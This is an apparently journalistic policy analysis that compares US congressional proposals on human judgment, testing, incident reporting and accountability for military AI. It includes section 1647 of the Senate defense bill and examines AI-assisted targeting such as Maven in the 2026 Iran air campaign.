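Suppose a crew fires a missile toward woods where it suspects there are tanks, and the missile picks one in the last few seconds. The directive would probably treat the missile as autonomous because nobody chose the specific tank. Under section 1647, the Department could argue that the crew had designated the class "tanks" and that no review is needed. That argument is weaker for a drone that searches a valley for two hours, since the drone does much more than guide itself at the end. But the section does not define terminal guidance, so the boundary would depend on how the Department's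 lawyers interpret the term.

This exclusion is wider than the tenth exemption, which requires an operator to designate the individual target. The committee seems unlikely to have written the narrower exemption if it meant to keep the wider exclusion. Replacing "target class" with "individual target" in the definition would make the exclusion and the exemption consistent.

### Prohibitions and the clause on wartime

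The three prohibitions allow exceptions only in "another statute", so the secretary could not waive them, as Slotkin's bill would allow. The clearest of the three would bar AI from making the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee did not take up Gillibrand's ban on using AI to select nuclear targets.

The surveillance prohibition now adds very little to existing law. Coons and Reed required a warrant based on probable cause, though with an exception that may have undone most of the rule. The committee's version bars surveillance and data analysis "not otherwise permissible under the Constitution of the United States", which the Department already may not conduct, with or without AI, and it exempts activities that follow applicable law.

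The clause limiting the section's scope may weaken this prohibition further. Under that clause, systems outside the two covered categories "are not subject to the requirements of this section". A program that maps the phone contacts of protesters in Ohio is neither a lethal weapon nor part of a lethal attack, so government lawyers could argue that the surveillance ban doesn't cover it. Their opponents could reply that the prohibition binds the secretary rather than any system, and that Congress would not have written a ban that covers almost nothing. That reply is reasonable, but a privacy rule should be clear enough not to depend on it.

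The ban on lethal force without human judgment has no such problem. However, a "rule of construction" near the end of section 1647 may matter more than Slotkin's waiver would have. Under that rule, nothing in the section may be read as preventing the "rapid development and deployment" of military systems that rely on AI in a national security crisis, a military conflict or a war.

If the Army wanted to send a drone to a war before the under secretary had reviewed it, waiting for the review would delay deployment, perhaps by months. The Army could claim that section 1647 can't be read to require the wait. Slotkin's waiver came with an error comparison, notice to Congress and a one-year limit. The rule of construction, which the committee wrote in a year when the United States was at war with Iran, has none of these conditions and doesn't specify who decides that a crisis exists.

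The rule of construction can also be read more narrowly. Such rules help people interpret unclear provisions and don't normally cancel clear ones. On this reading, the rule might speed up a review or settle a doubtful case in favor of deployment, but the ban on lethal force without human judgment would still apply. This seems right for the prohibitions but is less convincing for the reviews, because a review works by delaying deployment until someone has checked the weapon.

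The same clause describes the whole section as "temporary in nature" until the technology matures enough to need less direct oversight. It sets no end date and does not assign anyone to decide when that has happened. The section would stay in force until Congress repealed it, but officials could cite the clause to support a lenient interpretation.

### Incident reports, other AI sections and section 1653

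Under section 1647, the Department must maintain a central repository of incidents, including near misses. Units must report the kinds of events that Kelly's bill lists, including cases where a system selected a wrong target but nobody attacked it.

The Department must model its reporting on aviation safety systems as far as practicable. It must also look for trends and pass the findings on to the people who design systems, train operators and write procedures. This is probably the most practical part of section 1647. But the text sets no deadline for a report, doesn't require anyone to stop using a system that keeps failing, and doesn't require the yearly report to Congress to include any incidents.

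Two nearby sections would add some monitoring. Section 1645 requires yearly briefings through 2030 on how the Department deals with attempts to manipulate its AI. The briefings must cover whether it can watch in real time for malfunctions and unintended behavior in the AI systems it uses. Section 1642 requires binding security standards by 15 December 2027 for AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. The standards must cover what an agent may do, how the Department monitors its behavior, and what happens after an unauthorized action. They could apply to an agent that gathers intelligence on possible targets even if section 1647 doesn't, but they are meant to ensure security, not accurate targeting.

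Section 1653 is a separate provision titled "Requirements for human oversight of use of force by the Department of Defense". Only its title was available for this comparison. Section 1647 omits Schiff's proposed requirement to identify an accountable commander, and the title of section 1653 doesn't show whether the committee included that requirement there.

Section 1647 also leaves out Schiff's tests with civilians present and his twice-yearly reports on operations. It doesn't include Gillibrand's notice to Congress before high-consequence uses or her requirement that Congress vote before the Department fields most autonomous weapons. It also omits Slotkin's reference to the 2023 directive, so the Department could still rewrite any part of the directive that section 1647 doesn't cover.

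### The negotiated text

The full Senate did not pass the committee's bill before negotiators settled on a text. The last action BillTrack50 (2026) lists for the bill is on 23 July 2026, when a motion to take it up was withdrawn. Negotiators combined the committee's version with the bill the House had passed on 22 July (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Senators outside the committee therefore had little chance to amend section 1647 in public.

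The two starting points differed on every major subject.

| Subject | Senate committee, section 1647 | House defense bill |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Bars lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" | Orders the Department to update its policies within a year |
| AI used in targeting | Software that supports "the validation of a target" or later steps | Systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on force |
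| Incident reporting | Central repository, with no deadline for reports | "Prompt" reports, with a duty to fix faults that an official rates department-wide |
| Directive 3000.09 | Puts a changed version of its reviews into law | Leaves its content to the Department |

The House text covers more software than the Senate text, including systems for operational planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But the Senate text imposes duties that the Department could not remove by revising its own policy.

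Combining the House's coverage with the Senate's duties would give Maven and similar programs real rules on testing, review and training. If the bill instead took the Senate's coverage and the House's discretion, the Department would have only a short list of subjects to consider for a small set of systems. If negotiators dropped both provisions, the directive would remain the main rule, in whatever form the Department gives it under the president's order.

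The agreed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Its first two titles, on procurement and research, list a section on "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed surface vessels but none on human control over force. This is only weak evidence about whether the bill kept the safeguards, because neither chamber had put its safeguards in those titles.

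Negotiators usually record what they did with each chamber's proposals in a joint explanatory statement. The one accompanying this bill was not available for this comparison either, so it is also unclear here why they kept or dropped the AI sections.

Public summaries don't show which safeguards the agreed bill kept. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA*, a one-page list of highlights that appears to describe the agreed bill, mentions autonomous systems only as a technology to accelerate, but a list that short leaves out nearly everything in a bill of this size. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reports that the agreed text keeps the name "Department of Defense". The Senate committee's bill had a section renaming it the Department of War, so negotiators did not accept everything the committee had approved.

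As of 9 December 2026, the latest reported step was the release of the bill's text on 8 December. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, and the president then had to sign it.

If section 1647 survived, its effect would depend heavily on the wording of the list of covered targeting steps, the exclusion for a "target class", and the rule about crises and wars. A final law could keep the title, the reviews and the three prohibitions but still exclude most current uses of AI in targeting.

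### The case against limits in law

Opponents of statutory limits argue that such limits would slow the military down, help China, and duplicate policies the Department already has. The administration's general orders support the arguments about speed and duplication. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June told agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and Hegseth's January order demanded that vendors accept any lawful use of their models. Both came before the committee's markup, so neither is a response to section 1647, but they suggest that the administration wants commanders to have new AI quickly and considers existing law a sufficient limit.

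The concern about speed is reasonable. In a war, engineers may need to change a drone's software every few weeks because the enemy keeps changing how it jams or hides. Section 1647 would give the testing director much more work while the office faces a large budget cut, so drones could be held up for lack of testers. This is a stronger argument for hiring testers than for testing less, but troops would face delays if Congress required the testing without funding it.

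Coons and Reed answer that oversight lets the military adopt AI with confidence. Their argument is strongest for faults that testing can find easily, such as a program that confuses water trucks with launchers, and weaker for a repeat review of a drone that has worked well for three years and barely changed. The committee could have shortened repeat reviews for systems with a good record in the incident repository.

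The argument about China is that a rival that skips such reviews could field better weapons sooner. The committee's summary describes the present as the most dangerous period since the Second World War and names China first among America's adversaries (Senate Armed Services Committee). The bill would also let the Pentagon create a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, which would be the first new one since Space Command returned in 2019, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

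Whatever its merits, the argument about China applies much more to other proposals than to section 1647. Gillibrand's proposal would ban most autonomous weapons until Congress voted for them. Schiff's rule on lost communications, read strictly, would stop drones from choosing targets under jamming, and American forces should expect jamming in a war over Taiwan. Section 1647 requires manual control under jamming only where the design makes it appropriate, so a drone that chooses targets while jammed could still be lawful.

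In June, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to the leaders of both armed services committees. Its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asked Congress to give service members "final decision-making authority" over the use of lethal autonomous weapons. ARI cited Vice President Vance's remarks and argued that safeguards would make the United States stronger and preserve its "moral authority and decisiveness". Section 1647 doesn't clearly grant this request, because a commander's judgment before launch may be enough to comply.

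Moral authority is also difficult to weigh against a faster weapon. It is easier to assess Senator Gallego's warning that an accident with a hastily fielded weapon could lead the United States to lose its overseas bases. The strength of that warning depends on how likely such an accident is, which nobody outside the Department can estimate well, but it shows that fielding weapons quickly can reduce military advantage as well as increase it.

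Section 1647 copies many of the directive's rules, which gives some support to the claim that existing policy is sufficient. But the overlap also makes it harder to argue that the section would cripple the military. If the Department already follows the directive, most of the added work would come from the three-year limit, the coverage of targeting software and the incident repository.

The main reply is that the Department can change its policy at any time, and the president has told it to. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for robust guardrails in the 2027 NDAA to protect safety, ethics and the Department's legal obligations. But Congress is slow to fix mistakes in statutes, and section 1647 contains several. The reasonable division is to put lasting duties into law, such as human judgment over lethal force and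 the reporting of failures, and to leave test methods to the Department.

The Department's dispute with Anthropic also strengthens the case for a statute. The Department objected to a company deciding which lawful military uses of AI to allow. Many people who disliked how it treated Anthropic would agree that elected officials should set such limits. If contracts can't contain the limits and the directive can change every year, only Congress can set lasting ones.

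## How the proposals agree and differ

The seven bills and the two chambers' defense bills cover many of the same subjects, often in the same words, but they would constrain the Department of Defense to very different degrees, and even a limit set in law can be weak.

In the table, section numbers refer to the proposal in that row. For the Coons and Reed bill and H.R. 9729, the letters refer to subsections of the new section that each bill would add to title 10.

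| Proposal | Human judgment | Operator competence | Testing | Post-deployment monitoring | Accountability and records | Prohibitions | Waivers or exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin, S. 4113 | "Appropriate levels", plus supervision, §2(b)(3) | Only through the 2023 directive, §2(b)(3) | 2023 directive, §2(b)(3); error comparison for waivers, §2(c) | Only through the 2023 directive, §2(b)(3) | Notice of waivers, §2(c)(2) | Nuclear launch, surveillance, lethal force, §2(b) | One-year renewable waiver, §2(c)(1) |
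| Coons and Reed, S. 4707 | "Appropriate levels", (b)(1) and (e)(3) | Training on limitations, (f)(5) | Test director, realistic conditions, (f) | Watch for changes, (c)(2)(B) and (f)(12) | Yearly report, no records rule, (h) | Nuclear launch, surveillance, lethal force, (e) | Ten exemptions, (d); legal update, (c)(6) |
| Schiff, S. 4697 | Commander's "ultimate" control, §3(b)(1) | Training reviewed quarterly, §3(e)(4) | With civilians present, §6(c)(1) | Changes, §3(g); incidents, §6(f)(4) | Named commander and strike records, §3(b) | Seven uses, mostly surveillance, §7(b) | Review exemptions, §4(e); wider ones, §10 |
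| Gillibrand, S. 4656 | Decision-maker able to override, §4(c) | Training on failure modes, §4(c)(2) | Before approval, §3(c)(1) | Required, content left open, §3(c)(7) | Accountable person or chain, §4(b); logs, §3(c)(6) | Nuclear targeting and launch, surveillance, most autonomous weapons, §6(a) | Excepted weapons, §6(d); late notice, §3(d)(3) |
| Kelly, S. 4682 | Ultimate human responsibility, §2(3) | Manual skill tests, §3(c); certification, §7(b) | Test director certifies, §4 | Incident repository, §6 | Targeting records, §3(b)(5) | No banned uses; no fielding uncertified, §4(b) | Design qualifiers, §3(b); interceptors, §9 |
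| WARP Act, S. 4683 | None | Study of skills and overreliance, §2(c) | Of people only, §2(d)(3) | Skills over three years, §2(e)(2) | Reports with recommendations, §2(e) | None | None |
| H.R. 9729 | Oversight, approval or human-in-the-loop, (a)(2); second source, (a)(3) | None | None | None | Responsible people identified, (a)(1) | None | Missile and other defenses, (b) |
| Senate committee's defense bill | "Appropriate levels" and ultimate human responsibility, §1647 | Manual skill tests, §1647; skills study, §1649 | Test director, §1647 | Incident repository, §1647 | Records, §1647; chain of command, §1653 | Nuclear launch, surveillance, lethal force, §1647 | Ten exemptions and a crisis clause, §1647 |
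| House defense bill | Policy on intervention, §1524 | Policy on training, §1524 | Policy on testing, §1524 | Incident program, §1502 | Responsible people identified, §1524 | None | Left to the Department, §1524 |

Just Security finds that the Senate bills converge on human judgment, operator competence, testing, monitoring and accountability, and prohibitions. The bills do share these subjects, but a provision on one of them may impose a binding duty, require a study or order that a policy be written.

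Six of the seven bills restrict how the Department uses AI, and each of the six loosens its restrictions with a waiver, an exemption or a qualifier. The seventh, the WARP Act, does not restrict the Department's use of AI.

The two bills with Republican sponsors, the WARP Act and H.R. 9729, are the only ones that neither ban a use of AI nor require an official to approve a system. The Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted three bans into its defense bill, so these two bills may be milder because their sponsors picked subjects on which they already agreed, not because Republicans reject stricter rules.

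### Weapon type, risk or use

Suppose the Army has a program that recognizes trucks in video. It installs one copy in a drone that attacks by itself, gives another to analysts who nominate targets, and uses a third to count its own trucks at a depot. A bill that regulates by weapon type would cover only the first copy. Gillibrand's bill, which regulates by use, would cover the first two. Coons and Reed's proposal would cover all three and grade them by risk.

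Each approach makes a different person's judgment decisive. An approach based on weapon types depends on the lawyer who interprets the definition. One based on uses depends on someone noticing that a unit has started using old software for a new purpose. One based on risk levels depends on the official who assigns the level, who may be under pressure to avoid delaying a program.

A proposal's scope depends as much on how it defines the regulated act as on how it defines the weapon. Slotkin's ban covers "lethal force". Kelly's standard also covers non-lethal force, but only if that force is "kinetic" (physical), so the standard would not apply to a system that jammed a hospital's radios by mistake.

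### Policies, duties and qualifiers

Congress uses a statement of policy to tell officials what it wants, and courts use it to interpret the rest of a law, but by itself it seldom makes any particular act unlawful. Gillibrand's sentence that AI "may not substitute for accountable human judgment" is one such statement. Her ban on most autonomous weapons sounds narrower, but it would bind the Department much more tightly because it is a direct command.

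Qualifiers can weaken even mandatory duties. Kelly's design rules apply "to the maximum extent practicable", Gillibrand's approval requirements "as appropriate to the application", and Schiff's continuous monitoring "to the greatest extent possible". These phrases mostly qualify duties that depend on engineering, where some flexibility is sensible. But none of the three bills requires the Department to record why it did less than the full duty. Requiring a written reason, with a copy to Congress, would keep the flexibility and let Congress see when the Department uses it.

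The bills also differ in whether they refer to a fixed or a changing version of the Department's own rules. Slotkin's bill refers to the directive as it stood in January 2023, and Schiff's refers to the AI ethics principles as they stood in January 2025. H.R. 9729 leaves in place the directive "or any successor regulation", so the Department could still rewrite it. Kelly's bill requires consistency with "Department of Defense policy", which presumably means the policy in force at the time.

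Kelly's amendment to the Senate defense bill would set a separate standard that a rewritten directive could not contradict. It does not mention the directive, and the Department could still change the directive's senior review, exemptions and waiver. Small Wars Journal overstated the amendment's effect when it reported that the amendment codifies the directive and would effectively override President Trump's order to rewrite it.

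### Who certifies, and who is independent

Kelly's bill would stop the Department from fielding certain autonomous weapons until the director of operational test and evaluation certifies them. The director, who reports directly to the secretary and doesn't develop weapons, is the most independent official that any of the bills would have decide on fielding.

Schiff's bill requires three senior officials to verify a weapon "jointly", which presumably means any one of them can block it. Under Gillibrand's bill, the secretary could give the decision to the under secretary whose office developed the system. Coons and Reed assign it directly to the under secretary for research and engineering. Slotkin's bill requires the secretary to sign each waiver personally, which makes clear who is to blame but does not make the review more independent.

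Who produces the evidence also matters. Kelly's bill requires "independent" adversarial testing but doesn't specify whom the testers must be independent of. The director would judge reliability by the Department's own standards, and an under-resourced director would have to rely heavily on the program office's own tests.

None of the bills gives a certifying role to an auditor outside the Department, such as the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Gillibrand's bill comes closest to requiring outside approval, because Congress would have to vote to allow an otherwise banned weapon. But members would depend on a classified annex, written by the Department, for the military justification, the legal opinion and the plan for reducing risk.

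### What Congress receives

The notices in Slotkin's and Gillibrand's proposals are sent around the time of fielding, so they mostly describe how the Department expects a system to perform. Schiff's bill requires reports on operations, which can show how the system actually performed. Kelly's requires a classified briefing at least twice a year on "trends, systemic risks, and corrective actions" from the incident repository.

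The committees would learn most by comparing test results with incident reports. If tests predicted that a drone would misidentify 1 percent of civilian vehicles and incident reports suggested 3 percent, members could ask why the rates differed. None of the bills requires the Department to make that comparison.

Schiff's bill would require the report that would help most with enforcement. Twice a year, the secretary would have to list every fielded system that the Department can't certify as compliant, and the requirements each one fails. The report would go to the armed services, intelligence and judiciary committees, but not to the appropriations committees, which control the Department's money. Kelly's reports, the yearly report under the Coons and Reed bill, and Slotkin's certifications would all go to the appropriations committees.

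### What follows from a breach

None of the seven bills contains a penalty, a funding cutoff or a right to sue.

In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, the anthropologist Roberto González asked what penalties violators would face and said that a law enforced only by a reprimand would be pointless. The bills don't provide for even a reprimand. Existing law partly fills this gap, because Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice lets a court-martial punish a service member who violates a lawful general order. The Department could therefore make many of these rules enforceable by issuing them as orders. But it could choose not to, and military law generally doesn't apply to the civilian officials who approve weapons.

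Lawsuits are unlikely to help much either. The Administrative Procedure Act sometimes lets people ask a court to stop unlawful agency action even if the statute being violated doesn't mention lawsuits, but it excludes military authority exercised in the field in wartime. A student in Ohio whom the Department had illegally tracked would have a better claim than a family hit by a drone abroad, but would first have to show that the tracking happened.

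The 2023 bill on autonomous nuclear launch offers a precedent for a funding cutoff. Under the Antideficiency Act, officials who spend money that Congress has not made available can face discipline, and prosecution if they do so knowingly and willfully. A budget officer would therefore have a personal reason to refuse a payment for a banned weapon. But a broad cutoff could ground a useful drone because of a missing log. Congress could reserve cutoffs for the outright bans and, when reports are overdue, withhold part of the budget for the secretary's office until they arrive.

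The bills' strongest consequences apply to systems, mainly before fielding. A weapon that fails certification under Kelly's bill, or an application that fails approval under Gillibrand's, stays out of service. The consequences after fielding are much weaker, except in Schiff's bill, which orders the Department to stop using systems that fail the initial review but also seems to allow their continued use. The twice-yearly compliance reports must give any justification for the "continued fielding" of noncompliant systems and have no end date, so the drafters seem to have expected some of these systems to stay in service indefinitely.

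A breach of H.R. 9729 might have no consequence. A unit that skipped the second-source check and struck a school would have broken the required procedures, but the bill doesn't require anyone to investigate, suspend the software or tell Congress.

### "Appropriate" judgment or "meaningful" control

The best argument for the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is that it can cover weapons that need different kinds of control. A soldier with a rifle can look at each person before firing. The crew of a gun that shoots down missiles can't approve each shot in time, so the crew and its commander exercise judgment earlier, when they decide where to switch the gun on and what it may fire at. The gun would be useless if its crew had to approve every shot, but a rule written only for the gun would be far too loose for a rifle.

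Critics object that the word sets no minimum. González called it a "loophole that's likely to render the proposed legislation meaningless". Those who prefer "meaningful human control" generally want the law to state what conditions human involvement must meet to count. Just Security raises the question of how much time, information and independence an operator needs, and finds that none of the Senate bills fully defines meaningful control.

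Changing the adjective would not settle this. Paul Lushenko, a lecturer at George Washington University, told Small Wars Journal that both phrases are open to interpretation. He said the argument that designers can build checks into the weapon complicates matters further. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told the journal that developers' decisions affect outcomes more as systems become more autonomous. If she is right, a standard that covers only the operator will leave out many important decisions.

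The word "meaningful" does not appear in any of the seven bills, although sponsors use it to describe them. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly refers to "meaningful human judgment". The Office of Rep. Tom Barrett also promises "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its announcement of H.R. 9729, but that phrase is not in the bill. The bill's official title refers to "appropriate levels of human command responsibility", while the rule itself refers only to "human command responsibility".

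Press coverage has also made "appropriate" sound stricter than it is. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the Senate committee's text under a headline about a ban, but the committee would ban only lethal force without appropriate judgment. In Gillibrand's bill, appropriate human judgment is compatible with a weapon that attacks without a person's approval, because a request to field a banned weapon must describe the appropriate levels of judgment that people will exercise "even if the system operates autonomously during the engagement phase".

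Most of the bills deal with interceptors separately, which weakens the missile-defense argument for flexibility. The bills from Schiff, Coons and Reed exempt many interceptors, as does H.R. 9729. Gillibrand's bill excepts some from its ban, and Kelly's has a clause protecting supervised ones. The word "appropriate" is then needed mainly for harder cases, such as a drone that has lost its radio link or a missile that nobody can call back.

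### Does Kelly's definition satisfy both sides?

Just Security describes Kelly's definition as the closest to a real account of human control. The definition requires a commander or operator to be able to understand the weapon's context, supervise or stop its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law.

The crew of a missile-defense gun can learn the local air traffic, set rules for what the gun may shoot at and switch it off. They can't approve each shot, but the definition doesn't require that, so the gun meets the definition, which is the result the side favoring flexibility wants.

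A rifle with software that suggests targets also meets the definition, because the soldier decides whether to fire. But it could meet the definition even if the soldier had one second to look and no way to check the suggestion. Critics of "appropriate" wanted a minimum standard that requires more judgment where more is possible, and the definition does not require this.

Whether a drone that hunts tanks without a radio link meets the definition depends on how the wording is read. People must be able "to supervise, intervene in, or terminate" force, "thereby guaranteeing human responsibility when appropriate given system design". If "when appropriate given system design" limits only the guarantee, people must always have this ability, so a drone they cannot contact or a missile they cannot recall fails. If the phrase also limits the ability, the drone may pass. This looser reading is more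 likely because the bill's design rules clearly limit the ability in the same way.

The word "or" creates another weakness. An operator who can watch a drone attack but can't stop it can arguably "supervise" it, and on a literal reading that might be enough.

Kelly's definition largely answers the case for flexibility but only partly meets the demand for minimum conditions. His bill requires information for operators, but it sets no minimum time to decide and doesn't require an independent way to check the machine. The definition is still better than the word "appropriate" alone, because an investigator could test whether an operator understood the area or had a working off switch.

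A better standard would let the level of control after launch vary, but require tighter limits before launch when operators will have less control. A drone with a reliable link might be allowed to search for two hours, while one that nobody can contact might be allowed only 20 minutes, over a valley that scouts had checked that morning, and only against tanks. Gillibrand's proposal already requires limits on time and place for the weapons it exempts from its ban, and Schiff's requires the weapons it covers to stay within such limits, but neither tightens the limits as control weakens. Adding that rule to Kelly's definition would address most of both concerns, although limits set in advance can't help if refugees enter the valley five minutes after launch.

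### Where the agreement is real

The proposals agree most firmly on nuclear launch. Four of the seven bills and the Senate committee's bill would keep AI from launching nuclear weapons or deciding to launch them, though they differ in how they treat targeting and advice. The shared limit would require little change from the Department, since US policy already calls for human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

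The bills also agree that the Department should test weapons in realistic conditions before relying on them, but they differ on what counts as passing. Only Slotkin's bill compares the machine's errors with those of people.

The Senate proposals restrict lethal force in different ways. Only Slotkin's bill and the Coons and Reed bill ban lethal force without meaningful human judgment in roughly those terms, though Just Security lists it among the red lines that the proposals share. Gillibrand bans most autonomous weapons instead, while Schiff and Kelly rely on rules about design and command.

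"Responsibility" hides the widest differences. Suppose a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank and kills a family:

- Schiff's bill would have a commander designated as accountable for that strike or its class.
- Gillibrand's would identify a person or chain accountable for the whole application.
- H.R. 9729 would identify whoever was responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating the attack.
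- Kelly's would ask whether someone was able to stop the drone, without naming anyone.
- Coons and Reed would have "personnel" remain responsible, also without naming anyone.

Section 1653 of the Senate committee's bill might settle some of this because, according to Just Security, it requires regulations that keep the use of force under a clear, accountable human chain of command. But the Department would write those regulations, so the section may not determine whether the lieutenant colonel or the four-star admiral is accountable for the tractor.

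"Monitoring" also has two meanings: watching a drone during an attack, and tracking how that model of drone performs over months of service. Coons and Reed use it for both, while Schiff's and Gillibrand's monitoring rules mainly concern the second. Even if nobody could watch a drone in flight, its performance over time could still be monitored very well if units reported every mistake and engineers studied the reports. An operator who watched every flight could still miss that the drone's error rate had doubled since spring.

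## Targeting software and the pace of strikes

Monitoring a drone in flight does not correct a mistake made hours earlier, when software first labeled the target. The US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the best public test of how the proposals would handle such mistakes. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, says in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that a person always made the final decision to strike, but she worries that people may rely too much on the system. If a person approved every strike, the campaign would probably have met the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard.

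### What Maven does

Project Maven is a program that the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to combat units. The Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that came out of it, puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. At Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

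In the Pentagon's demonstrations, vision software finds a possible target and marks it with a yellow box on the user's screen. The user can select the target and compare the distance, fuel and time to strike for each aircraft or missile that could hit it. An algorithm can propose and rank these options. The user then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems.

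Maven also includes language models. A former technology chief of the program told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action, and find patterns in thousands of detections.

The best public measure of Maven's speed comes from Army exercises in 2023 and 2024. A targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a celebrated Iraq war cell of more than 2,000.

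Much less is public about accuracy. In early tests, Maven recognized fewer tanks than human analysts did, but those results are now dated. CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically since the Army exercises but gives no error rate, and the Pentagon gave none in its briefing on the first days of the war. At the same error rate, a force that strikes 1,000 targets a day hits ten times as many wrong targets as one that strikes 100.

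### What the figures from Iran show

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave the first-day count at a 2 March briefing, which the Department of War published as *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. CENTCOM supplied the count for the first two days, which WDEF reported in *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, and gave the count to 6 April in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The 96-hour figure comes from a court declaration by Stanley, quoted in C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026). The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported Israel's total. Just Security attributes the combined total to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm.

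| Period | Whose strikes | Count |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | United States | More than 1,000 targets |
| First 48 hours | United States | More than 1,250 targets |
| First 96 hours | United States | More than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets |
| 38 days, to 6 April | United States | More than 13,000 targets |
| 38 days | Israel | About 4,000 targets |
| 40 days | Both | 17,000 targets |

The first-day figure is the most famous, but it is the weakest evidence of AI's ability to find targets. Caine credited months, and in some cases years, of planning against these targets. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, American forces worked from a target list CENTCOM had long maintained. The figure therefore shows how many known targets the force could hit in a day. Maven may have helped a great deal with that, since someone had to match 1,000 targets with aircraft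 and missiles.

After the tenth day, the American pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. CSIS attributes this to aircraft maintenance, tired crews and, probably, a shortage of new targets once the original list ran out, because staff still had to identify and validate each new target and plan the strike. If so, Maven had sped up this work but not removed the need for it.

CSIS and Just Security both describe the first day of strikes as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but neither explains the basis for the earlier limit. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) reports that the 1991 Gulf War opened with strikes on 150 targets, and that air forces rarely declared more than 250 in a day before October 2023. Airwars thinks AI is probably adding to American target lists but says its exact role is unclear. Israel's air force also used AI targeting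 in Gaza and Lebanon, so the historical comparison is consistent with AI increasing the pace of strikes.

Stanley made the most direct official claim in his declaration. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports that he credited Maven with enabling the strikes of the first 96 hours and called them a testament to the efficiency that a government version of Grok made possible. He did not explain how anyone used Grok. The government filed the declaration to help defeat a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power xAI's data centers, so it had a reason to stress Grok's importance. CSIS identifies Claude, a competing model from Anthropic, as the model behind Maven's language tools and cites reports that the military used Claude in Iran.

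The munitions counts also differ widely. About 57 hours into the war, Caine said that American forces had delivered tens of thousands of pieces of ordnance, while Stanley's declaration gives a figure of just over 2,000 munitions in 96 hours. Caine may have included small munitions, or Stanley may have counted only the strikes that Maven supported.

The word "target" is just as ambiguous. Israel's 4,000 targets contained about 6,700 components, because one target can be a whole base. CSIS cites a Pentagon count of more than 15,000 American and Israeli targets by day 14. That count can't be in the same units as the total of 17,000 for 40 days, since the United States alone was still striking at least 300 targets a day in the third week. The difference matters to anyone who reviews targets, because a base with seven buildings can count as one target even though someone has to check all seven.

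### One target, step by step

Suppose a satellite photographs an industrial district, and Maven labels a water delivery truck beside a warehouse as a missile launcher. An analyst accepts the label and nominates the truck as a target, attaching a language model's summary of old reports about the warehouse. An algorithm ranks the truck 40th of 600 targets and pairs it with a fighter jet that will be nearby in two hours. A military lawyer reads the file, a colonel approves the strike, and the pilot drops a satellite-guided bomb on the coordinates.

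The table shows whether each proposal's main rules would cover the software or the decision at each step. The "strike" column concerns the bomb, which uses no AI.

| Proposal | Image analysis | Nomination | Ranking and pairing | Legal review | Approval | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Coons and Reed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |
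| Schiff | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
| Gillibrand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kelly, S. 4682 | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably | No |
| H.R. 9729 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Senate committee, section 1647 | Unclear | Probably | Partly | Probably | Probably | No |
| House, section 1524 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The WARP Act would let the Department of Defense study analysts who accept such labels but wouldn't regulate any of the steps. A "yes" for section 1524 means only that the Department must have a policy.

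In the first step, the software selects what the analyst looks at. The documentation that Gillibrand's bill requires might have saved the driver if it had included a warning to analysts about water trucks. Section 1647 might not apply at this step, because the Department could argue that nobody has begun to validate the target.

The nomination introduces another mistake, which is harder to see. Perhaps the language model left out a line in one of the old reports about the warehouse becoming a water depot. The analyst checked the picture but read only the summary. Gillibrand's logs would help an investigator find the omission later, but her bill doesn't require the analyst to open the original reports. Just Security warns that people may not object to AI's contributions early in the cycle, even though these can shape what people decide at the end.

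The order in which software ranks targets determines which ones people consider first, but Section 1647 doesn't include ranking in its list of steps. The section does cover software that works out an attack's timing and geometry, which probably includes assigning a jet to strike a truck. Section 1524 expressly includes software that matches weapons to targets.

"Legal review" in the bills usually means that lawyers check whether a weapon or system is lawful before anyone fields it. The lawyer in this example has to decide whether one strike is lawful, and none of the seven bills appears to set a minimum for that check. The lawyer also depends on the file. If it wrongly describes a water truck as a missile launcher, the strike looks lawful and nothing in the file would reveal the error.

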